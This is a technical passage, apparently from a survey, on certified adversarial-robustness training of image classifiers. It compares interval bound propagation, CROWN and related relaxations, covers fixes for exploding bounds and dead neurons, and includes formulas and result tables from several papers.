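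Loss fusion can also give a tighter bound. The classifier in the earlier example has margins of 1 and 5 at one point of the box and 5 and 1 at another, and we assume that they add up to 6 everywhere in between. Bounding each margin separately gives a loss bound of 0.55, because it combines two minima that never occur together. With loss fusion, the two straight lines have the same slope, so the upper bound on S depends only on the sum of the margins, which is constant. The loss bound is then 0.32, which is the true worst case.

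Xu and colleagues prove that the fused loss is never higher than the loss computed from the lower ends of the margin intervals used to construct its linear bounds. In fast training these intervals have to come from IBP, since a backward pass for each margin would bring back the computation that fusion removes. The theorem then guarantees a bound at least as tight as IBP's, but not necessarily as tight as the original CROWN-IBP bound.

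On a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, an epoch took 12 seconds with ordinary training, 22 with IBP, 56 with the original backward pass and 33 with loss fusion. On TinyImageNet, with four graphics cards and batches of 100 images, the original version ran out of memory on all four architectures that Xu and colleagues tried. With loss fusion, training took three to five times as long as ordinary training.

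Their software also derives the bounds automatically for any network, in the way that deep learning libraries derive gradients, so they could use architectures with many branches and shortcuts. These are the results on TinyImageNet at 1/255:

| Network | IBP, clean error | IBP, verified error | Loss fusion, clean error | Loss fusion, verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional | 78.54% | 87.96% | 78.42% | 87.31% |
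| DenseNet | 78.40% | 86.87% | 77.96% | 85.44% |
| WideResNet | 73.54% | 85.15% | 72.18% | 84.14% |
| ResNeXt | 78.94% | 87.70% | 78.58% | 86.95% |

The tighter bound lowered both errors on every network, but by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Switching from the seven-layer network to WideResNet changed both errors more than changing the bound did.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gains over IBP were larger, with verified error about two to three points lower. The best network reached a verified error of 66.62%, slightly below the 66.94% of Zhang and colleagues.

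On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels and a perturbation radius of 1/255, the WideResNet of Xu and colleagues had 83.77% clean error and 91.27% verified error, compared with 84.04% and 93.87% for the IBP network of Gowal and colleagues. The improvement may not come from the bound alone, because the two networks have different architectures and Xu and colleagues give no IBP result for theirs.

### CROWN on networks trained with IBP

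CROWN gives much tighter bounds than IBP on ordinary networks, so it should certify at least as many images on any network. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite on networks trained with IBP. They trained a four-layer convolutional network at each radius and verified the same weights in three ways:

| Test set and radius | Interval bound | CROWN | Polytope bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
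| MNIST, 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% | 99.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

At a perturbation of 0.3 on MNIST, IBP certified 89% of the test images and CROWN only 35%. Each IBP certificate is a proof, so the networks are as robust as the interval bound indicates, and the extra errors in the other two columns come from the verifiers.

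CROWN can give a looser bound than IBP because of the line it uses as a lower bound on an unstable ReLU. Suppose the neuron's input ẑ lies in [−1, 3] and the margin is its output plus 0.5. A ReLU is never negative, so the margin is at least 0.5, and IBP finds exactly this bound. CROWN bounds the output from below by the line ẑ because 3 is larger than |−1|. This line equals −1 at ẑ = −1, so CROWN's bound on the margin is −0.5 and the certificate fails. The line fits the ReLU better on average over the interval than the constant 0 does, but the bound depends on its value at one end. If a margin adds up the outputs of many such neurons, each contributes its own error.

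In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu and colleagues (2021) worked out when this can happen. IBP is a special case of CROWN that bounds every neuron with two flat lines, at ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). They prove that tighter lines lead to tighter bounds on the next layer and on the output. CROWN is therefore never looser than IBP if, for every neuron, its lower line is at or above IBP's and its upper line is at or below IBP's over the whole input interval.

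The upper line always meets this condition, because it reaches the height u only at the right-hand end. The lower line of an unstable neuron meets it only when α = 0, which keeps the line at zero, the same as IBP's lower bound. Any positive slope takes the line below zero for negative inputs. CROWN's usual rule, which sets α to either 0 or 1 for each neuron, therefore gives no guarantee. In the example, α = 0 restores the bound of 0.5.

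The rule with α = 0 can give a looser bound than the usual rule. In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.6, it gives −1.2, the same as IBP, while the usual rule gives −0.3. Both bounds are valid, so a verifier can compute both and keep the higher one.

The finding also fits how IBP training works. The loss depends only on flat lines, so gradient descent finds weights that suit them, even if sloped lines work badly for those weights.

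### Linear bound propagation and ParamRamp

Full CROWN is too slow for large networks even as a verifier, because each layer needs its own backward pass through all the earlier ones. Lyu and colleagues propose a faster version, linear bound propagation (LBP). It gives every neuron a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the pixels, and computes each layer's bounds from those of the layer before. The number of steps therefore grows in proportion to the depth instead of its square. LBP also needs less memory than full CROWN, although each bound still takes one coefficient per input coordinate, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

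LBP is looser than CROWN because it has to fix the two functions for each neuron before it is clear how later layers will combine them. LBP gives the same bounds as a forward method that Xu and colleagues had described, provided that no line slopes downwards.

Lyu and colleagues prove an order among the methods for lines that meet the condition above. LBP is at least as tight as IBP. Taking the hidden ranges from LBP and then running one backward pass from the margins gives tighter bounds still, and full CROWN gives the tightest. CROWN-IBP is also at least as tight as IBP.

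On networks trained with IBP, however, these tighter methods improve the result only a little, at least at large radii, where even an exact solver certified few more images than the interval bound.

Lyu and colleagues also observed that most neurons die during IBP training, outputting zero for every image. A dead neuron's interval has zero width, which tightens the bound, but the neuron adds nothing to the classification. To replace the ReLU, they designed the parameterised ramp (ParamRamp), which is almost flat for negative inputs, rises with slope 1 up to a turning point, and is almost flat again beyond it. Each neuron's turning point is learned during training.

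With a ReLU, a neuron is insensitive to small perturbations only when its output stays at zero. With ParamRamp, the output can also stay near an upper level that is not zero and differs from neuron to neuron, so some neurons can be insensitive to the perturbation and still distinguish between classes. ParamRamp never decreases, so the interval rule applies unchanged. Networks with ParamRamp reached what was then state-of-the-art verified error on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

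## Exploding bounds, dead neurons and short schedules

One epoch of IBP training takes little more than twice as long as an ordinary epoch, but the published results took many epochs. Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues trained for 2,000, and the radius reached its target only after 900 of them. Training often failed when the radius was increased faster. Two groups looked for the cause in the hidden layers.

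### Runs that stall

In *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues re-implemented the 2018 recipe and found that some runs got stuck. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, the large network's clean error soon fell to about 20%, but its verified error stayed at 100% for more than 100 epochs. On MNIST at 0.4, a small network did not converge when ε rose 2.5 times as fast as in the original schedule.

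They then measured the widths of the intervals in the hidden layers. When IBP training converged, it kept these widths under control, although the loss depends only on the bounds at the output. In the fast MNIST run the widths never settled. Morawiecki and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the 2018 loss, the sum of the squared interval widths in all K layers:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert u_k - l_k \rVert^2$$

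With this penalty, the fast MNIST run converged. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, verified error after 100 epochs was more than 20 points lower than with plain IBP on the same schedule.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the large network's final verified error from 65.89% to 63.89% but raised its clean error from 40.55% to 52.04%. On SVHN at 8/255, the large network's verified error rose from 52.37% to 59.16%. The researchers suspect that the original schedule was too long for their method and that the network learned quickly and then overfitted.

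The CIFAR-10 figures from Morawiecki and colleagues are also hard to compare with other work. With the penalty, their small network reached a verified error of 60.12% at 8/255, while the lowest figure Mao and colleagues list for that radius, from newer methods and a larger network, is about 64.6%. The error is possibly lower because Morawiecki and colleagues measured the radius after normalising the images, as Mirman and colleagues had done, which would make the task much easier, but this is not clear from the paper.

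### How fast the intervals widen

Shi and colleagues calculated how wide the intervals are before training starts. In a layer with fan-in n, meaning each neuron has n inputs, the width of a neuron's interval is the sum of its input widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If the weights are random and independent of the widths, the layer multiplies the expected width by n·E|W|, where E|W| is the average absolute weight.

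The ReLU then halves the expected width. Random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so every interval is as likely as its mirror image. For example, [−1, 3] and [−3, 1] both have width 4, and the ReLU turns them into [0, 3] and [0, 1], whose average width is 2. The same holds for any such pair, because the two output widths add up to the original width.

Let Δᵢ be the interval width at layer i, before the ReLU. Its expected growth from one layer to the next is

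$$\frac{E(\Delta_i)}{E(\Delta_{i-1})} = \frac{n}{2}\,E|W|$$

Shi and colleagues call this the difference gain. If it is 1, the widths stay stable. If it is larger, they grow exponentially with depth. (The first layer has no ReLU before it, so its factor is twice as large.)

By default, PyTorch draws each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the layer's fan-in. The average absolute weight is then 1/(2√n), and the difference gain is ¼√n. A 3 × 3 convolution over 64 channels has a fan-in of 576, so its gain is 6, and four such layers widen the intervals by a factor of 6⁴ = 1,296. Fully connected layers after a convolution widen them even more. Shi and colleagues plot the explosion for a small untrained network whose second, third and fourth layers have fan-ins of 576, 576 and 43,264. By the formula, the gains are 6, 6 and 52, which together widen the intervals by a factor of almost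 1,900.

The bounds explode because standard initialisation methods aim to keep the clean signal at the same size from layer to layer. The clean signal is a sum of n terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so weights of size about 1/√n preserve its size. Interval arithmetic adds absolute values, which cannot cancel, so keeping the interval widths stable requires weights of size about 1/n.

Shi and colleagues measured the gain for several initialisation methods, averaging over 100 random draws:

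| Starting weights | Formula | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, PyTorch default | ¼√n | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Normal, variance 1/n | √(n/2π) | 2.07 | 9.57 | 13.54 | 72.2 |
| Orthogonal | none given | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| Kaiming normal, variance 2/n | √(n/π) | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
| Kaiming uniform | ¼√(6n) | 3.20 | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 |
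| IBP initialisation | 1 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Gowal and colleagues had used orthogonal weights, with a gain of almost 10 in a layer of fan-in 576.

The paper labels the first row Xavier initialisation, but the usual Xavier rule also depends on the number of outputs. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.init* (2019), the documentation of the library's initialisation methods, the uniform version has a range of ±√(6/(fan-in + fan-out)). With equal fan-in and fan-out, this gives a gain of about 10.4 at n = 576, not 6. For Kaiming uniform, the paper gives the formula ¼√(3n), which also yields 10.4, although the paper's measured gain is 14.70. The formula in the table above follows from PyTorch's definition and matches that measurement. Neither slip affects the argument, since the gain grows like √n under every standard method.

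Shi and colleagues regard the long ramp-up as an inefficient way to find better starting weights. While ε is small, training can shrink the intervals gradually, so that the weights suit interval arithmetic by the time ε reaches its target.

### Starting weights of size 1/n

The first remedy is to choose starting weights with a gain of exactly 1. IBP initialisation draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation

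$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{n}$$

The average absolute value of such a weight is σ√(2/π) = 2/n, and multiplying this by n/2 gives 1. For n = 576, σ is about 0.0044, while PyTorch's default weights have a standard deviation of about 0.024.

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so their widths add too. This doubles the expected width even if the layer itself has a gain of 1. Shi and colleagues suggest dividing the sum by 2 before the next layer uses it.

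Smaller weights also shrink the clean signal. Each layer multiplies its variance by (n/2)·Var(W), which is π/n with IBP initialisation. At n = 576, the signal's standard deviation falls by a factor of 13.5 per layer. Kaiming normal weights keep the signal constant but widen the intervals by a factor of 13.5 per layer. The width of the intervals relative to the signal is the same in both cases, just as propagation tightness does not depend on the scale of the weights.

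The faint signal can be a problem early in the ramp-up, when ε is close to zero and training is almost the same as ordinary training. Shi and colleagues give this as a reason the initialisation did not help on its own in their experiments.

### Neurons that are always off

Their second finding is that IBP training can make ReLU neurons inactive, because this narrows the intervals in all later layers and can reduce the loss. An active neuron passes the full width of its interval to the next layer, while an inactive one passes on nothing. For example, if a neuron's input lies in [1, 3], its output interval has a width of 2. If training lowers the neuron's bias by 3, the input lies in [−2, 0] and the output is exactly 0.

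A neuron that is off for some images and on for others helps the network tell them apart. If it is off for every image, it cannot do this, and it also blocks the gradient. Small changes to its incoming weights no longer change the output, so training has no signal for switching it on again, and the network loses capacity that it cannot easily recover.

Shi and colleagues found that in CNN7 without batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 91% of neurons were inactive, 7% active and 2% unstable. A shorter ramp-up made the imbalance worse.

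This is less of a problem for CROWN-IBP, because its linear bounds are exact for active neurons as well as inactive ones. About 19% of its neurons were active even without any measure to balance the two. Lyu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with ParamRamp, while Shi and colleagues used the ReLU and tried to keep more neurons active.

Mao and colleagues list sparser activations among the general properties of certified networks, so a large share of inactive neurons does not in itself mean that training has failed.

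### Batch normalisation in every layer

Earlier researchers had used batch normalisation in some layers of some networks, but Shi and colleagues put it after every convolutional and every hidden fully connected layer. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean, which moves the intervals towards zero and makes a neuron less likely to be off for the whole batch.

To see whether this step or the division by the standard deviation matters more, they trained CNN7 with each one separately:

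| Batch normalisation | Active neurons | Inactive neurons | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.37% | 90.57% | 57.36% | 69.91% |
| Subtracting the mean only | 13.48% | 84.73% | 55.36% | 68.07% |
| Dividing by the standard deviation only | 16.94% | 80.40% | 54.41% | 67.78% |
| Both | 21.30% | 75.90% | 51.72% | 65.58% |

Both steps increased the share of active neurons and lowered both errors. Shi and colleagues conjecture that dividing by the standard deviation activates more neurons because it makes optimisation easier, so the network relies less on switching neurons off to reduce the loss. Batch normalisation also helps ordinary training, so the table does not show how much of the improvement comes from the better balance.

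The derivation of IBP initialisation assumes a network without batch normalisation, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that normalisation may weaken the initialisation's effect. The initialisation shrinks the clean signal until its standard deviation is below 1, so normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation, widens the intervals again. When training starts, the scale of the weights cancels almost completely, because halving all the weights in a layer halves both the interval widths and the standard deviation.

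Shi and colleagues checked whether IBP initialisation still had any benefit. During the first epoch of training CNN7, the logarithm of the ratio between the interval widths at the last hidden layer and the input was 11.56 with IBP initialisation and 16.29 without it. If this is the natural logarithm, IBP initialisation made the intervals roughly 100 times narrower. A few epochs later the values were 11.24 and 11.90, so most of the advantage had gone. Shi and colleagues do not explain the early advantage. They may have measured the last layer's width before its normalisation, or the optimiser's steps may be larger in proportion to small weights.

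Batch normalisation is also easy to implement wrongly. Mao and colleagues found two errors in published code:

- When a batch is too large for the graphics card, programs split it into parts and add up the gradients. Some code then computed the mean and standard deviation separately for each part, which defeats the purpose, because the quality of these statistics depends on the batch size. Mao and colleagues compute them once, from the full batch.
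- In methods that combine a clean loss with an adversarial one, some code ran the PGD attack with averages accumulated over earlier batches and computed the clean loss with the statistics of the current batch. The two losses then belonged to slightly different networks. Mao and colleagues use the current batch's statistics throughout.

### Two penalties during the ramp-up

The third remedy is a pair of penalties, or regularisers, which Shi and colleagues add to the loss only until ε reaches its target. The first keeps the intervals narrow. Let $\bar\Delta_0$ be the average width of the input box, $\bar\Delta_i$ the average width at hidden layer i, and m the number of hidden layers. Then

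$$L_{\text{tight}} = \frac{1}{\tau m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\!\Big(0,\; \tau - \frac{\bar\Delta_0}{\bar\Delta_i}\Big)$$

The tolerance τ is 0.5 in all their experiments, so a layer is not penalized until its intervals are more than twice as wide as the input box. A layer with intervals ten times as wide as the box contributes (0.5 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8, divided by m. A layer's contribution stays below 1/m however wide its intervals become, whereas the penalty of Morawiecki and colleagues grows with the square of the width.

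Because of this limit, the penalty is almost flat when the intervals have exploded, so its gradient does little to narrow them. Starting with narrow intervals avoids this problem, which may be why Shi and colleagues found that the penalty fell faster when they combined it with IBP initialisation.

The tightness penalty also needs batch normalisation. Without it, a network can satisfy the penalty by shrinking all its values, which narrows the intervals but does not make classification more robust.

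The second penalty balances active and inactive neurons. Let $c_j$ be the centre of neuron j's input interval and $\bar c$ the average centre in the layer. Two ratios compare how much the active and inactive neurons contribute to the layer's mean and variance:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_{\text{active}} c_j}{-\sum_{\text{inactive}} c_j}, \qquad q_i = \frac{\sum_{\text{active}} (c_j - \bar c)^2}{\sum_{\text{inactive}} (c_j - \bar c)^2}$$

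If both ratios are near 1, the layer is balanced. The penalty applies when either ratio falls below τ or rises above 1/τ:

$$L_{\text{relu}} = \frac{1}{\tau m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\max\!\big(0, \tau - \min(p_i, \tfrac{1}{p_i})\big) + \max\!\big(0, \tau - \min(q_i, \tfrac{1}{q_i})\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a layer has 3 active neurons with centres at 1 and 12 inactive ones with centres at −1. Then p is 3/12 = 0.25. The average centre is −0.6, so q is 7.68/1.92 = 4. Both ratios are outside the allowed range of 0.5 to 2, and the layer adds 1/m to the penalty. Using only p would miss some unbalanced layers. For example, if the 12 inactive neurons were paired with a single active neuron with its centre at 12, p would be 1. But q would be 12, so the layer would still be penalised.

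Almost all neurons are unstable at the very start, so Shi and colleagues apply this penalty only once a layer has at least one active and one inactive neuron. The full training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{IBP}}(\varepsilon) + \lambda_0\Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_{\text{target}}}\Big)\big(L_{\text{tight}} + L_{\text{relu}}\big)$$

where the first term is the loss on the worst-case logits at the current ε. The penalties fade as ε grows and vanish when it reaches its target.

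The weight λ₀ was 0.5 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, values from 0.1 to 2 gave average verified errors between 65.42% and 66.91%, so λ₀ does not need very careful tuning.

Training on interval widths is also used outside image classification. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* uses interval bounds as penalty terms when training surrogate models, which are networks that stand in for a more complicated calculation.

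### Results with short schedules

On CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues used one epoch of warm-up, 80 of ramp-up and 79 at the full radius. They raised ε exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that, which keeps it small for longer at the beginning. For comparison, they trained plain IBP and CROWN-IBP with loss fusion on the same schedules, also with batch normalisation in every layer. These are the verified errors for CNN7, computed with the interval bound:

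| Test set and radius | Epochs | IBP | CROWN-IBP | IBP with all three remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 70 | 12.03% | 12.04% | 11.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70 | 69.88% | 71.29% | 68.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 160 | 67.01% | 69.67% | 65.58% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 80 | 82.84% | 83.35% | 82.36% |

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures are averages over five runs. On CIFAR-10, the average verified error was 65.58% and the best run reached 65.03%. Xu and colleagues reported 66.62% after 2,000 epochs, and Lyu and colleagues reported 65.08% after 3,200. The earlier papers did not repeat their main runs, so the average may be the fairer figure to compare with theirs. It is better than the result of Xu and colleagues but worse than that of Lyu and colleagues.

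Clean error also fell in every row, for example from 53.80% with plain IBP to 51.72% with the three remedies at 160 epochs on CIFAR-10. Two residual architectures, Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt, improved in the same way on CIFAR-10 but were still slightly worse than the simpler CNN7.

CROWN-IBP did worse than plain IBP on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite with long schedules. Loss fusion seems to need many epochs. Without loss fusion, CROWN-IBP reached 66.93% on CIFAR-10 in 160 epochs, about the same as plain IBP. Batch normalisation also helped CROWN-IBP, but the initialisation and the penalties made no significant difference, probably because CROWN-IBP's bounds are already tighter.

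On TinyImageNet, the 82.36% is almost two points below the 84.14% that Xu and colleagues had reached in 800 epochs with a larger network. But plain IBP with full batch normalisation reached 82.84%, so the initialisation and penalties account for only about half a point of the difference. Xu and colleagues also cropped the images to 56 × 56 pixels, whereas Shi and colleagues used the full 64 × 64.

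On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the remedies reduced verified error from 48.75% to 47.15%, about the same reduction as at 8/255. But a version of CROWN-IBP that keeps its tighter bound throughout training reached a lower error at this radius, 43.61%.

### What each remedy contributes

Shi and colleagues also trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with different combinations of the remedies, five times each. The table gives the average verified error:

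| Combination | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.18% | 69.43% |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 71.12% | 69.21% |
| Batch normalisation in every layer | 69.88% | 67.01% |
| The same, with IBP initialisation | 69.60% | 67.63% |
| The same, with IBP initialisation and the tightness penalty | 68.96% | 66.74% |
| The same, with IBP initialisation and the balance penalty | 69.38% | 66.46% |
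| The same, with both penalties but ordinary initialisation | 69.29% | 66.34% |
| All three remedies | 68.81% | 65.58% |

With 160 epochs, batch normalisation accounted for 2.4 of the 3.9 points gained. Almost all of those 2.4 points came from normalising the one hidden fully connected layer, which earlier versions of the network had left unnormalised. This layer has by far the largest fan-in, 32,768, so its intervals widen the most. With 70 epochs, batch normalisation added only 0.3 points, while the initialisation and penalties added 1.1.

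IBP initialisation on its own made the 160-epoch result 0.6 points worse, but it improved the result by 0.8 points when both penalties were in place. The standard deviations across runs were mostly 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain. Shi and colleagues report that the initialisation helps more in deeper networks, where the bounds explode more. On a ResNeXt for TinyImageNet, it lowered the verified error on the training images, especially in the early epochs.

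Plain IBP, without any of the remedies (first row), reached 69.43% in 160 epochs, while Zhang and colleagues got no lower than 70.81% with the long schedule and a similar network. Part of the reduction in epochs must therefore come from other settings, such as the batch size, the learning rate and the shape of the ε schedule. This experiment did not separate their effects.

### Training time

The 160-epoch run took about 2 hours and 40 minutes on a single graphics card. On the same schedule, plain IBP took 2 hours and 26 minutes, and CROWN-IBP took almost 3 hours. The remedies add little time because the penalties reuse interval bounds that training already computes.

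IBP training for 3,200 epochs took about 17 times as much GPU time as the short schedule. The 2,000-epoch schedule of Xu and colleagues took 22 times as much, and CROWN-IBP with ParamRamp took the most of the methods compared, about 58 times as much.

The shorter schedules made it practical to repeat runs and tune settings, and later researchers widely adopted the remedies. Mao and colleagues use the initialisation and batch normalisation for every certified training method in their benchmark. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) re-tune the penalty weight together with the warm-up and ramp-up lengths, and note that all the leading methods use the penalties.

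## Why tighter bounds have often trained worse

IBP has often produced better networks than tighter relaxations, even though a tighter bound is closer to the true worst-case loss and so should be the better training target. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) measured this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* by training one small convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.3 with five relaxations. They used IBP, CROWN, CROWN-IBP with β kept at 1, Wong and Kolter's polytope bound, and hBox, which tracks linear dependencies through affine layers and stable neurons but uses the IBP box for unstable ones.

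To compare tightness, they trained a network of the same design in the ordinary way and computed the share of test images that each relaxation certified at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07. Each relaxation's tightness score is the area under its curve of certified share against radius.

| Relaxation | Tightness score on the ordinary network | Certified accuracy after training with the relaxation |
|---|---|---|
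| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Polytope | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

In repeats of the comparison with other networks and datasets, IBP came first in five of six cases and was 0.7 points behind CROWN-IBP in the sixth. All the radii were large (0.3 or 8/255). Tighter bounds often do better at small radii, as the polytope method had already done on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

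Jovanović and colleagues certified each network with the relaxation used to train it, which leaves open whether the verifier caused the differences. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, checked every network with the same complete verifier. IBP training still gave the highest certified accuracy on a three-layer network at both radii they tested on each of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

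A short theorem by Jovanović and colleagues suggests that the optimiser is responsible instead. Suppose one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, so that it certifies every image the other certifies, whatever the weights. The best network for the looser relaxation then has at least as high a certified accuracy under the tighter one. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so its best achievable certified accuracy is at least as high. But training with hBox reached only 83.7%, compared with 86.8% for IBP, so gradient descent must have found worse weights. The theorem doesn't cover CROWN, which can be looser than IBP on some networks. It is also about the number of certified images, whereas training minimises a loss.

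### Over-regularisation

Zhang and colleagues had already suspected that tight relaxations restrict the weights too much. They trained a four-layer MNIST network with CROWN-IBP and with the polytope method of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, raising ε from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs. In the second convolutional layer, they tracked the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron, which limits how much the layer can widen an interval.

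This norm grew throughout training with CROWN-IBP. With the polytope method, it never grew, and it began to shrink when ε reached about 0.2, around the time the verified error started to rise. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the polytope method tightens its bounds by keeping the weights small, which leaves the network too little capacity to classify well.

This evidence is weak because it comes from one layer of one small network and does not show that the small weights caused the errors. IBP also restricts a network heavily, as its sparse filters and high propagation tightness show. The conjecture therefore needs an explanation of why the polytope method's restriction would do more damage than IBP's.

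Zhang and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds can train worse because the networks that compute them are harder to optimize. The IBP computation is itself a ReLU network of the same depth as the original, which takes the images x − ε and x + ε as input and outputs lower bounds on the margins. Training this larger network with ordinary cross-entropy is the same as IBP training, and whenever it classifies an image correctly, the original network is certified on that image. The polytope bound also has an equivalent network, but a more complicated one, with indicator functions that sort the neurons into active, inactive and unstable. They think gradient descent optimizes this network poorly and lowers the loss in the crudest way, by shrinking the weights.

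### Jumps in the bound

Jovanović and colleagues call a relaxation continuous if its output bounds are continuous functions of the weights, so that a sufficiently small change in the weights changes the bounds only slightly.

CROWN's lower bound can jump when a weight changes only slightly, as in this example with a single weight w. Let the input x lie in [−1, 1] and the output be ReLU(x + w) + 1. For w between −1 and 1, the neuron is unstable, its input ranges over [w − 1, w + 1], and the smallest possible output is 1. If w is at most 0, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by 0, so its lower bound on the output is exactly 1. If w is above 0, the upper end of the range is larger in absolute value, so CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by the line x + w instead. The lowest value of that line is w − 1, so the lower bound on the output is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past 0.

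The bound is flat to the left of the jump, so the gradient there is zero and does not reflect the jump. To the right the bound has a slope of 1, so in this small example training would climb back to a bound of 1. In a large network, any unstable neuron can cause such a jump, and gradient descent may end up in a region it does not recover from.

hBox jumps when a neuron becomes stable. Take two copies of the same neuron and subtract one from the other, so that the true difference is always 0. While the neurons are unstable, hBox treats them as independent and gives a lower bound of −1 − w, which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both become stable, the copies cancel, and the bound jumps to 0.

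IBP has no such jumps, because it uses only continuous operations. The polytope bound is continuous too. Its slope u/(u − l) approaches 1 as l rises to 0 and approaches 0 as u falls to 0, so its lines meet the exact function without a jump.

Jovanović and colleagues then looked for jumps in a five-layer MNIST network with ordinary training. They moved the first layer's weights along the gradient and recorded the lower bound on one output. The bounds from hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP jumped, CROWN's most often, while those from IBP and the polytope relaxation did not. During certified training, hBox had most of its jumps at the start, when many neurons were switching between stable and unstable. CROWN had more jumps later, because a larger share of its neurons stayed unstable.

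### Sensitivity to the weights

Jovanović and colleagues use a second property, sensitivity, to explain why the polytope bound trained so badly, since discontinuity cannot. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ along the gradient and everything else stays fixed, each output bound is a piecewise function of δ, and each piece is a ratio of two polynomials. The sensitivity of a relaxation is the highest degree these polynomials can have.

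For IBP and hBox the sensitivity is 1, so the bound consists of straight pieces. CROWN and the polytope relaxation multiply by the slope u/(u − l), in which both u and l depend on δ. The next affine layer adds up many fractions with different denominators, which raises the degree again. With H hidden layers of M neurons each, the degree can reach

$$2 \cdot 3^{H-1} \cdot M^{H}$$

A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons gives a degree of 60,000. For CROWN-IBP, which computes u and l with interval arithmetic, the degree is 20,100. Functions of such high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

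These degrees are worst-case upper bounds. They don't indicate how large the coefficients are, and a polynomial of very high degree can still be nearly linear in the region that matters.

IBP is the only one of the five relaxations that is both continuous and insensitive, which fits its success. But the two properties do not predict how the other four rank. CROWN-IBP is discontinuous and sensitive, yet it trained better networks than the polytope bound, which is continuous but sensitive, in all six comparisons. It also beat hBox, which is insensitive but discontinuous, in four of the six. A yes-or-no label for each property is probably too coarse to explain the ranking.

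### Repairing one property at a time

Jovanović and colleagues tried many relaxations modified to remove discontinuity and sensitivity, but none trained better than IBP. One version of CROWN always uses the sloped line as the lower bound on an unstable neuron. This removes the switch at w = 0 but creates a new jump where a neuron becomes inactive. Using the sloped line for inactive neurons as well removes the new jump but makes the bound much looser. Both versions trained worse than the original CROWN.

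They ran a more controlled experiment by loosening IBP on purpose. One variant widens every interval by ω on each side before the ReLU. The other widens each side by an amount between 0 and ω that follows a sawtooth pattern, which makes it tighter but discontinuous. A parameter F sets the number of teeth. These are the average certified accuracies on MNIST at ε = 0.3 over four runs:

| Extra width ω | Continuous | Sawtooth, F = 1 | Sawtooth, F = 100 | Sawtooth, F = 1,000 |
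|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85.4% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 20.1% | 11.3% |

The tighter bound gives better results than the looser one when there are few jumps, but much worse results when there are many. At ω = 0.01 the differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The experiment shows that jumps can ruin training, but the teeth also get steeper as they get more numerous, so the gradients grow with F. Some of the failures at F = 1,000 may come from these larger gradients.

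### Smoothness of the loss

In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (2021), Lee, Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 with several methods. They measured how much the loss varied along the gradient direction and how much the gradient changed from one step to the next. IBP's loss varied little throughout. The polytope method had unstable gradients early in the ramp-up, and CROWN-IBP with β = 1 had unstable gradients in the middle of it.

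The tighter methods started with lower training loss, at 0.85 for the polytope method and 1.20 for CROWN-IBP, compared with 1.64 for IBP. By the end, IBP had the lowest test error, at 73.19%, compared with 73.91% for the polytope method and 75.82% for CROWN-IBP. Lee and colleagues think that the tighter methods fit the small radii early in the ramp-up, and that a rough loss landscape then keeps them from moving far enough to find weights that suit a large radius.

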